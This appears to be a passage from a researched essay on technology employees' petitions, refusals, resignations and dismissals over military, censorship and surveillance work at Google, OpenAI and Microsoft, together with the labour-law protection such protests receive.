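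Most employees outside the cloud division heard nothing about the contract until late February 2018, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. Staff then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times revealed it in early April, according to the version of the article posted by CNAS, a Washington think tank. It had nearly 4,000 by mid-May and more than 4,000 by 1 June, or roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff.

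About a dozen employees went further and resigned. Gizmodo (2018) spoke to several of them. Some objected to AI in drone warfare and some to any military work, and many felt that executives no longer listened. "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave," one said. Gizmodo judged in May that the pressure had done little to change the company's position. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told its staff on 1 June that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven."

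The cost of replacing a dozen people can't explain that decision, because the contract was probably worth much more. Greene had told employees it was worth $9 million, but later reports said Google expected $15 million at first and as much as $250 million as the work grew. She admitted in an internal note on 8 June that her figure had been wrong. The contract was also helping the cloud division get the security approvals it needed to sell to other agencies.

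Damage to Google's reputation is a better explanation, and the one Greene gave. She told staff that the company would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for it, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Executives had foreseen the risk. In emails from September 2017, later leaked to The New York Times, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief AI scientist, urged colleagues to keep any mention of AI out of the contract's publicity. Managers may also have feared that the first dozen resignations would lead to more, especially among AI researchers, whom every large technology company was then trying to hire.

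Google conceded less than the petition's signers wanted. They had asked it to cancel the Maven contract immediately, but it worked on the project for another nine months and then let the contract expire, which didn't break any promise to the customer.

#### Who took over the work

The Pentagon replaced Google with several companies. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, a Google senior vice president, told staff that an unnamed technology firm would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's algorithms also stayed in use. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work.

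Microsoft began Maven-related work worth about $30 million in 2019, and Amazon began work worth about $20 million in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Palantir benefited most, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project had brought the company "back to life." Cukor had hoped that Google would build what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war," a screen on which an operator could see targets and intelligence together. When Google pulled out, he called Palantir, which built a prototype within about six months. That prototype grew into the Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command now uses and which supported American strikes on Iran in 2026.

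Google's withdrawal may have slowed the Pentagon down. Kraus calls it a major setback, and one team member claimed that, without the delay, better AI might have prevented a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. That claim is speculative and comes from someone with a stake in the project. Maven also kept expanding in 2018, reaching more than 60 sites. The petition ended one company's contract and probably delayed the military, but it also led to the work moving to a firm whose employees were much less likely to object.

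### The air gap refusal

Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division declined their managers' request to build an "air gap," which physically separates one customer's computers from the other machines on a network. Cloud companies normally keep many customers' data on shared hardware, but intelligence and defence agencies often want separate hardware. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Google could not offer this.

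The engineers who refused to build the air gap feature did not want to help the government wage war, according to current and former employees cited in Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's most senior technical executive, listened to their objections and told them the feature would be postponed. Another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine" and treated them as heroes.

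The engineers refused a specific task and kept their jobs, so their case is a clearer test of refusal than anything that followed the Never Again pledge. As far as is known, they had not signed a public promise beforehand. They also did not need thousands of supporters, because they were the people Google had asked to do the work.

The nine engineers prevailed even though Bloomberg described the air gap as "not technically very difficult" and thought Google could easily have found other engineers. Reassigning nine people would also have been easy for a company of Google's size. But the nine were influential, and any replacements would have had to take over a job that admired colleagues had openly called wrong within the company. Hölzle may also have been sympathetic. In a 2013 meeting with him, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, several engineers threatened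 to resign, and he told them he supported them. Employees who refuse work may get further when an executive already partly agrees with them, and a later group could not count on that.

Bloomberg did not say how long the feature was postponed, and could not establish in June 2018 whether Google had abandoned it or still planned to build it. Google did eventually sell the capability, announcing in October 2021 a version of its cloud that customers could run with no connection to the internet or to Google. In 2024 it won authorisation to hold secret and top-secret US government data on that system. Google has not said whether the product draws on the 2018 design. The refusal delayed the capability by at most about three and a half years. The actual delay may have been shorter, because the later product was much more than one security feature and Google might have taken years to build it anyway.

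#### The JEDI withdrawal

The postponement may also have contributed to Google's decision in October 2018 to drop out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, a spokesperson said Google lacked some of the necessary classification clearances and "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit the AI Principles it had published in June. Bloomberg had already identified the missing air gap as an obstacle to winning parts of JEDI, so the nine engineers may have contributed to the clearance problem, and the Maven petitioners to the concern about the AI Principles.

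The employees' refusals deserve only limited credit for Google's decision not to bid on JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. Google was well behind Amazon and Microsoft in government cloud services before the refusals, and a company that expects to lose a bid has an incentive to cite its principles. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal dispute. In December 2022 Google won a place on its replacement, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, with its AI Principles unchanged.

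### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept revealed that the company was secretly building another, called Dragonfly, which would block results the Chinese government disliked. Critics also feared it would help the authorities identify people by their searches.

The first collective response was an internal letter requesting information, which about 1,400 employees had signed by mid-August. They complained that they did not have what they needed "to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine*. They also pointed out that Google had continued Dragonfly after publishing its AI Principles, and asked for a say in ethical reviews. Refusal pledges depend on the same kind of information, because engineers who don't know what their code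 is for can't tell whether their pledge applies to it.

A few people acted alone. The Intercept (2018) reported that one worker on Dragonfly left partly because of concerns about the project, and that another employee refused to join it. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned at the end of August and told The Intercept that about five people had left over Dragonfly. Google could easily absorb five departures. Poulson may have had more influence after he left, when he wrote to senators about the project and gave interviews. He then founded Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that searches government contracting records. He told Marketplace (2020) that he had found several hundred subcontracts linking Google to defence and law enforcement agencies, and he later uncovered the Maven work at Microsoft and Amazon.

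#### The letter and the strike fund

On 27 November a group of employees published an open letter under their own names, writing that "Google must drop Dragonfly" (Gizmodo). The letter had 445 signers a day later, according to The Intercept (2018), and more than 600 by 30 November. That was less than a sixth of the Maven total, but the Maven petition was internal, and these employees were criticising Google publicly.

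Google answered that its work on search was "exploratory" and that it was not close to a launch. But its search chief, Ben Gomes, had privately told staff that the aim was to launch between January and April 2019. The Register (2018) reported that workers on the project also said managers had pressed them to have it ready early in the new year.

Two days after the letter appeared, The Intercept published an account by Yonatan Zunger, a former Google security engineer, and three current members of the privacy and security staff. They said Dragonfly's leaders had shut them out of meetings and tried to rush the project past their review. Google replied that "privacy reviews are non-negotiable," in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*.

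Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer in the cloud division who had earlier helped the Never Again organisers, responded by calling for a walkout if Google launched Dragonfly without approval from the privacy and security teams. She offered to match the first $100,000 that colleagues gave to support strikers, and they reached that amount within hours, according to Boing Boing (2018).

A strike fund makes a threat more credible because it reduces what workers lose by carrying it out. This fund, at $200,000, was small. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported median pay of about $247,000 for 2018, including shares, so the fund would have replaced the full pay of 42 typical employees for one week. It would have lasted much longer if only those in real need had drawn on it, such as junior staff or people who risked losing a visa. The speed of the donations probably worried management more than the sum,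 because a colleague who gives $1,000 has already made a sacrifice that a petition's signer has not.

Fong-Jones's trigger for a strike was clear, and management could easily avoid it. Google could have launched censored search without setting it off by giving its privacy team a proper review and obtaining approval. In practice, the fund defended that internal procedure rather than opposing censored search as such.

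Fong-Jones had also said publicly that she would leave in February 2019 unless Google made significant changes to its policies. She kept that commitment, announcing her resignation in January and leaving the following month, although her complaints ranged well beyond Dragonfly. Her departure removed one of the company's most effective organisers and brought no visible concession.

#### Why the project ended

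Pichai told a congressional committee on 11 December 2018 that Google had no plans to launch a search engine in China "right now." Six days later The Intercept reported that the project had effectively ended after a confrontation with the privacy team. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying real searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to identify which results they would have to censor. The privacy staff had not reviewed this use of the data and were furious to learn of it from the press. Managers told the engineers to stop using the data, which removed one of their main tools, and moved several groups to other work. In March 2019 employees monitoring Google's code found that changes to Dragonfly had continued into the new year. Google denied that work was continuing. In July Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate committee that the company had terminated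 the project.

Google had been under outside pressure throughout. Human Rights Watch (2018) and other groups wrote to Pichai in August, and Fortune (2018) reported that the White House and many senators also urged Google to drop the project. Politicians were harder to ignore than 600 employees because Congress can investigate Google, regulate it and summon its chief executive. Google also seems to have still been waiting for permission from Beijing, since Gomes had told staff to be prepared so that "when the opening happens, we are ready for it." That permission might never have come, because the United States and China were in a trade war.

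The privacy team's objection was probably the immediate cause, because it is the only one of these pressures known to have stopped some engineers from doing specific work. The team's members were employees too, but they had authority that the letter's signers lacked. Withholding approval is part of a reviewer's job, so a manager cannot get around a refusal by finding a more willing engineer on another team. Political pressure then made it much riskier for executives to overrule the reviewers.

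The open letter and the strike fund are harder to credit with ending Dragonfly, since they came only weeks before the project collapsed. Employees probably contributed most through the leaks. Without them, the senators and human rights groups would not have known to object, and the privacy team might not have discovered how Dragonfly was using the data.

### The pledge that the staff won

Maven's petitioners had asked for a policy as well as a cancellation, and on 7 June 2018 Pichai published one. Alongside seven general objectives, Google listed four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy:

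- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm," with an exception where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance technology that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights."

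Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern the company's research and business decisions. He also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time," and said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The weapons clause was narrower than the petitioners' demand. A system that finds a person in drone footage does not itself injure anybody, and Google had always described Maven as a tool for flagging images for humans to review, so a lawyer could argue that its principal purpose was intelligence. Nobody had to settle the question, because Google had already decided to let the contract expire. But Walker's 2019 email shows how the company interpreted its own rules. Google's internal ethics review had approved the firm taking over Maven, and that firm could rent Google's servers for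 the work if it used only basic computing and not Google's AI services. Dragonfly was a second early test of those rules, and Google worked on it for months after promising to avoid technology whose purpose contravened human rights.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in a Google blog post titled *Responsible AI*. Fortune (2025) noted that the post did not mention the abandoned promises. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that the principles needed updating because AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, governments and standards bodies had developed common principles, and there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership." They argued that democracies should lead that competition, and that companies and governments that share democratic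 values should work together to support national security.

| | Petition, April 2018 | AI Principles, June 2018 | Google's position from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Never build "warfare technology" | No weapons or technology mainly meant to injure people | No specific exclusion |
| Surveillance | No separate demand | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific exclusion |
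| Overall harm | No separate demand | Excluded unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | Google weighs benefits against risks |
| Law and human rights | No separate demand | No technology whose purpose contravenes accepted principles | Work should "stay consistent with" those principles |
| Other military work | Google should leave "the business of war" | Continues in named areas | Continues, with national security as a stated aim |

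These are serious reasons to reconsider a policy written in 2018. They do not explain why Google had to remove the weapons clause in particular, since a company can support national security in many ways without building weapons. In a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office complained that the closest the post came to addressing the change was a vague commitment to pursue AI responsibly.

Employees objected, but less forcefully than in 2018, and no wave of resignations followed. One meme on Memegen, an internal message board, showed Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?" and another asked, "Are we the baddies?", according to a Business Insider report that Kastle FM republished. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Parul Koul, a software engineer and the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, called it "deeply concerning" that Google had dropped the commitment without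 input from employees or the public. The union represents only a small share of the workforce and has no contract covering the principles, so Google did not have to consult it.

Google had also made such protests harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says in Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that the company learned from the episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs had made employees more cautious. Several people who knew how to run a campaign, including Fong-Jones, Poulson and Laura Nolan, had resigned years earlier. Hirschman had warned that an organisation can lose its best critics in this way. Manson adds that many technology companies now place government work in particular departments and let objectors work elsewhere, which lets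 individuals avoid the work but gives them no influence over the contract.

The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. For part of that time it probably restrained Google, which cited the principles when it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI and mostly stayed out of the big military contracts its rivals pursued. It also gave employees a text to quote in arguments with their managers. But executives always decided what the pledge meant, and once the market for military AI had grown and rivals had begun to relax their own limits, Google's executives could delete it and face only a few days of bad publicity.

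The petitioners might have won a more durable commitment by asking for control over changes to the policy. Their letter called on Google to write, publish and enforce a policy, which left management free to change it. If Google had been required to give staff six months' notice of any change, they could have organised before the deletion, although management could have repealed that requirement too unless it was part of a contract. A clause in a union agreement would have been stronger, but no union at Google could negotiate one in 2018, and US employers can generally refuse to bargain over which products they sell.

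Google kept its internal ethics review process after it dropped the list. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to The Next Web. Employees who took part in that review could still influence a decision, even without a published promise to cite. Two months after withdrawing, however, Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

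## OpenAI in 2023: a threat of mass resignation

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, and within two days they won most of what they demanded. This was probably the most successful resignation threat technology workers have ever made. But the employees wanted their chief executive back and did not ask OpenAI to rule out any kind of work.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, later testified that the founders had "structured" the organisation "to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The mission was therefore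 a company pledge with an unusually strong enforcer, because OpenAI's executives, unlike Google's, answered to directors whose duty was to the mission.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In public they said little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman, and he quit that day along with three senior researchers.

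The directors had more detailed complaints, which the staff did not see. At the other directors' request, Sutskever had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported this from the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, another co-founder. Much of what is known about those days comes from that trial, but the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whose account was right.

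By Saturday, lawyers for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate his return, but that night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

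The staff letter appeared on Monday with about 500 signatures and had more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the remaining directors were still prepared to test whether people would really quit.

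The board relented late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Brockman also returned, but neither man immediately regained his seat on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed, although the letter had called for every director to resign.

### What the letter threatened

The letter was a petition to the board that included a threat to resign. Its signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had positions for everyone. They then wrote more firmly, "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign." They also demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the full text.

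The letter's wording left signers some room to retreat. Anyone who stayed could point to the "may" that came before "will", and "imminently" set no date. The signers were offering to do much the same work for a different employer, and nobody promised to turn down any particular work, so the letter was not a refusal pledge.

### Why the threat was credible

Nearly every factor in the resignation-threat model favoured the staff. Only 23 people had not signed, so the board could not reassign the work to them. The board could hardly make private retention offers either, because several of the executives who might have made them had joined the revolt.

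Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's staff could afford to leave, and it was far larger than the Google strike fund of 2018. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft had expected to spend nearly $25 billion on hiring Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff while matching their pay and equity, according to The American Bazaar. Divided equally among 770 people, that would be about $32 million each, though the leaders would presumably have received far more. Nadella was protecting Microsoft's investment. He wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's AI company, Courthouse News reported.

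OpenAI's value also lay largely in its staff. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so a team that moved to Microsoft could have resumed its work fairly quickly, while OpenAI would have struggled to replace it. Other firms were recruiting too, and the head of Salesforce publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Worried customers were also approaching competitors such as Anthropic.

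A pending share sale also gave employees a personal financial reason to want the old leadership back. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of stock from employees and other holders, at a company valuation of $86 billion. On the Monday, Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The Information reported that it was back on track once he returned.

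The same money made the threat less sincere. Employees who left for Microsoft would also have lost the share sale, and Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, as Sohail noted in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting. One current employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked," in a quotation reprinted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

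Yet a bluff like this one can lead to real resignations, because shares give employees a reason to stay only while those shares are worth something. If 400 of the signers had gone to Microsoft, OpenAI's shares would have lost much of their value, and the other 347 would have had little reason to stay. The directors therefore could not count on the signers' reluctance to leave.

The directors were also unusual opponents because they were not protecting profits. The signers accused them of saying that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission." If the directors believed that, the cost of replacing the staff might not have swayed them. But Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats," as Luciano-Adams reported. If the staff had moved, they would have built the same technology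 at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority. In the model's terms, the threat reduced V, the value of the disputed decision, because dismissing Altman would no longer have kept the technology under the board's control.

Sutskever gave a simpler reason for reversing himself. He feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he told the court that his reversal was "a Hail Mary."

### Pressure to sign

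Probably not all 747 signers had decided to leave. Sohail reports that some employees felt pressured to sign, and Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Over the weekend, staff increasingly pressed Sutskever to change sides.

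The people who signed early on Monday took some risk, because the board might have won. By that evening, abstaining was riskier than signing. Colleagues could easily work out who the last 23 people who hadn't signed were, and so could Altman if he returned. The late signatures are therefore weak evidence that anyone was willing to resign.

Employees also had reasons to sign other than money and fear. Many admired Altman, and the board had dismissed him without warning or a proper explanation. The signers complained that they had never received any written evidence, despite repeatedly asking for specific facts. Someone who cared a great deal about AI safety could have signed in good faith, believing that the directors were wrecking the organisation best placed to pursue it.

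### Whom the threat defeated

The staff had directed their threat at the board, the one body inside OpenAI that could hold its executives to the mission. Unlike Google's Maven petitioners, they had the support of most of their company's executives, its largest investor and several venture capital firms, some of which were exploring legal action against the board.

The directors' defeat weakened the enforcement of OpenAI's pledge, though they may well have handled the dismissal badly. Nadella called it "amateur city." He acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board. The American Bazaar reports that he opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud division during the Maven dispute, because of her ties to Google. He had no formal power over the appointments, and the initial ones included none of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft had suggested. But his priorities differed from those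 of the departing directors: "I didn't think the challenge was safety," he testified. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," and he rejoined the board.

The threat of a mass exit can overturn a decision within days. It is less clear whether it could impose an ethical limit, because nearly all the conditions that helped OpenAI's staff would be reversed. Suppose they had threatened to leave unless the company delayed a profitable model for a year of safety tests. Microsoft, which wanted to sell the model, would have had no reason to offer them jobs. Winning would have reduced the value of their own shares, at least for a while. Executives could have bought off the most valuable signers,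 and far fewer than 97 per cent of staff would probably have signed.

Safety researchers had less leverage at OpenAI the following year. The company disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. It later dissolved the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. She could have looked for another job inside the company but chose to leave, and testified that "it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work."

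### The exit agreements

Employees who wanted to leave in protest and explain why faced a further obstacle. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars, according to the passage quoted in Willison (2024).

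Documents that Vox published five days later included a letter giving departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases, the papers OpenAI sent expired after seven days. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual."

According to Sohail, a typical equity package at OpenAI was worth about $2 million over four years. An engineer who resigned halfway through would give up about $1 million not yet earned, as happens at most start-ups. Under OpenAI's terms, the engineer could also lose the $1 million already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Growth in OpenAI's valuation would have raised both sums.

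These terms made resigning publicly much more expensive than resigning quietly, which shielded the company from the kind of bad publicity that had helped end Google's work on Maven. An OpenAI researcher who spoke out after resigning, as Jack Poulson did after leaving Google, could have lost a large sum of money. Because the terms were secret, employees who stayed could not tell whether a former colleague was silent because they were content or because they had signed a contract.

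At least one person, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, left without signing the agreement and expected to forfeit a large sum, according to Vox (2024). He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful.

Altman apologised the day after the first story, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found Altman's signature on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company powers over employees' equity, though this does not prove he had read the relevant clauses. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later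 said in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Even if OpenAI never used the provision, departing employees would sign if they believed the threat.

OpenAI changed the terms within about a week of the first story. It promised not to cancel vested equity, whether or not someone had signed, and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Former staff still could not disclose confidential information.

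### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that workers are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments lack effective oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, they wrote, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

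- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay or equity;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns publicly as well, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

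The letter was a petition for a company pledge. The signatories did not threaten to resign, and most had already left. They accepted that workers should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then. OpenAI's concessions in May had already met much of the first demand. The fourth demand went considerably further, because it would have protected some disclosures that an ordinary confidentiality agreement forbids.

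The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Less than seven months earlier, 747 OpenAI employees had signed a letter calling their board incompetent, but those employees had the support of senior executives and a job offer from Microsoft.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The lack of detail made the warning easier for the company to dismiss, but it is also to be expected from people who were still bound by confidentiality agreements and were asking for permission to say more.

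## Dismissals over Israeli cloud contracts, and what the law protects

Employees at Google and Microsoft have campaigned for years against selling cloud computing and AI to Israel's government and military, and both companies have dismissed protesters. Google kept its contract. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, though probably more because of a newspaper investigation than the staff campaign. In these dismissals, US law has so far given very little protection to workers who oppose what their employer sells.

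### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 Israel's finance ministry chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud services to government bodies, including the military, under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Its terms reportedly forbid the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or stopping work because of a boycott. Google left Project Maven by letting a short contract expire, but Nimbus runs for at least seven years, so leaving it to satisfy staff would probably have meant breaching the contract.

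That October, workers at both companies published an anonymous letter in The Guardian urging their employers to pull out. More than 90 people at Google and 300 at Amazon had signed it internally, compared with about 4,000 for the Maven petition. The letter grew into a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid. In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer interrupted a company event in New York, shouting, "I refuse to build technology that empowers genocide." Google dismissed the engineer for disrupting the event, so the case does not show what would happen to someone who quietly declined an assignment.

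On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. According to Legal Newsline, which drew on a later court order, more than a dozen people in Sunnyvale went to the office floor of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and some taped a banner inside his window. About ten left when security told them to. Five stayed and read out their demands on a livestream, and police arrested them that evening. Police also arrested four people in New York. Google dismissed 28 employees within days and about 50 in all. It said all of them had been directly involved, which the organisers disputed.

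The 50 dismissed workers were roughly 0.03 per cent of the workforce of Google's parent company. By dismissing them, Google accepted the same replacement costs it would have faced if they had resigned, so a threat to quit would probably have achieved nothing.

On 29 April the workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law. According to Claims Journal, they argued that their protest was "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work." The NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), which appears to be the docket for their case, still listed the charge as open in May 2026 and showed no further steps, though such dockets omit some actions.

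### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft workers launched a similar campaign in May 2024, named after Azure, the company's cloud platform. Their petition asked Microsoft to end its Azure contracts with the Israeli government and to protect employees who spoke up for Palestinians. In October, Microsoft dismissed two employees who had held a vigil for Gaza at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Security had told them to move it to public land nearby.

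The protests became more disruptive in 2025. In April two engineers interrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary celebrations. The company dismissed one and made the other, who had given notice, leave early. In August protesters set up a camp at headquarters, and a week later some of them occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft dismissed four more employees.

Microsoft had already investigated the protesters' main complaint. In May, after staff concerns and press reports, Microsoft (2025) announced that its own review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. On 6 August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers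 of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

#### Staff, journalists and shareholders

Employees had protested before both reviews, but only the second followed a detailed report about one unit's use of Azure and led Microsoft to act. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian and explained that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) also links the decision to the newspaper's allegations. Smith had a reason not to credit people who had occupied his office a month earlier, but Microsoft announced the second review before the encampment began, which supports his account.

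The Guardian's reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, so some employees probably helped by leaking them. Leaks had also done more than open protest to end Google's Dragonfly project. The campaign may still have made the story harder for executives to ignore. Smith addressed his announcement to employees and said he knew many of them cared about the subject.

Shareholders seem to have mattered less. In the summer of 2025 more than 60 investors filed a resolution asking Microsoft to report on how well it checks whether customers are abusing human rights. They held about $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion, and the vote took place in December, after the cut-off. Investors in Google's parent company raised the issue of Nimbus in 2022, but Google's founders control a majority of the votes.

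Microsoft could also act without losing much business. Its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could enforce them against Unit 8200 alone and keep the rest of its business with Israel's defence ministry. The unit planned to move its data to Amazon, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. The protesters had wanted a complete break and were still asking for one in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

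In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on security customers and new channels for employees to report concerns (Edelson, 2026, *After the storm over the IDF and 8200*, ynet, in Hebrew). The channels could make Microsoft's terms easier to enforce, because employees on a project may notice a breach long before a journalist does, but managers would still decide how to respond.

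### When US law protects a protest

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers from punishing most private-sector workers for protected concerted activity. To be protected, workers must act together or on behalf of a group, and for "mutual aid or protection," which broadly means improving their situation as employees. The Act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors.

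In July 2026 the NLRB's lawyers applied this test to the 2024 vigil at Microsoft and concluded that the company had lawfully dismissed the two organisers (NLRB, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190*, 2026). They reasoned that the vigil aimed to make Microsoft cut ties with Israel, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and collect money for relief, and that none of these aims concerned the organisers' own jobs.

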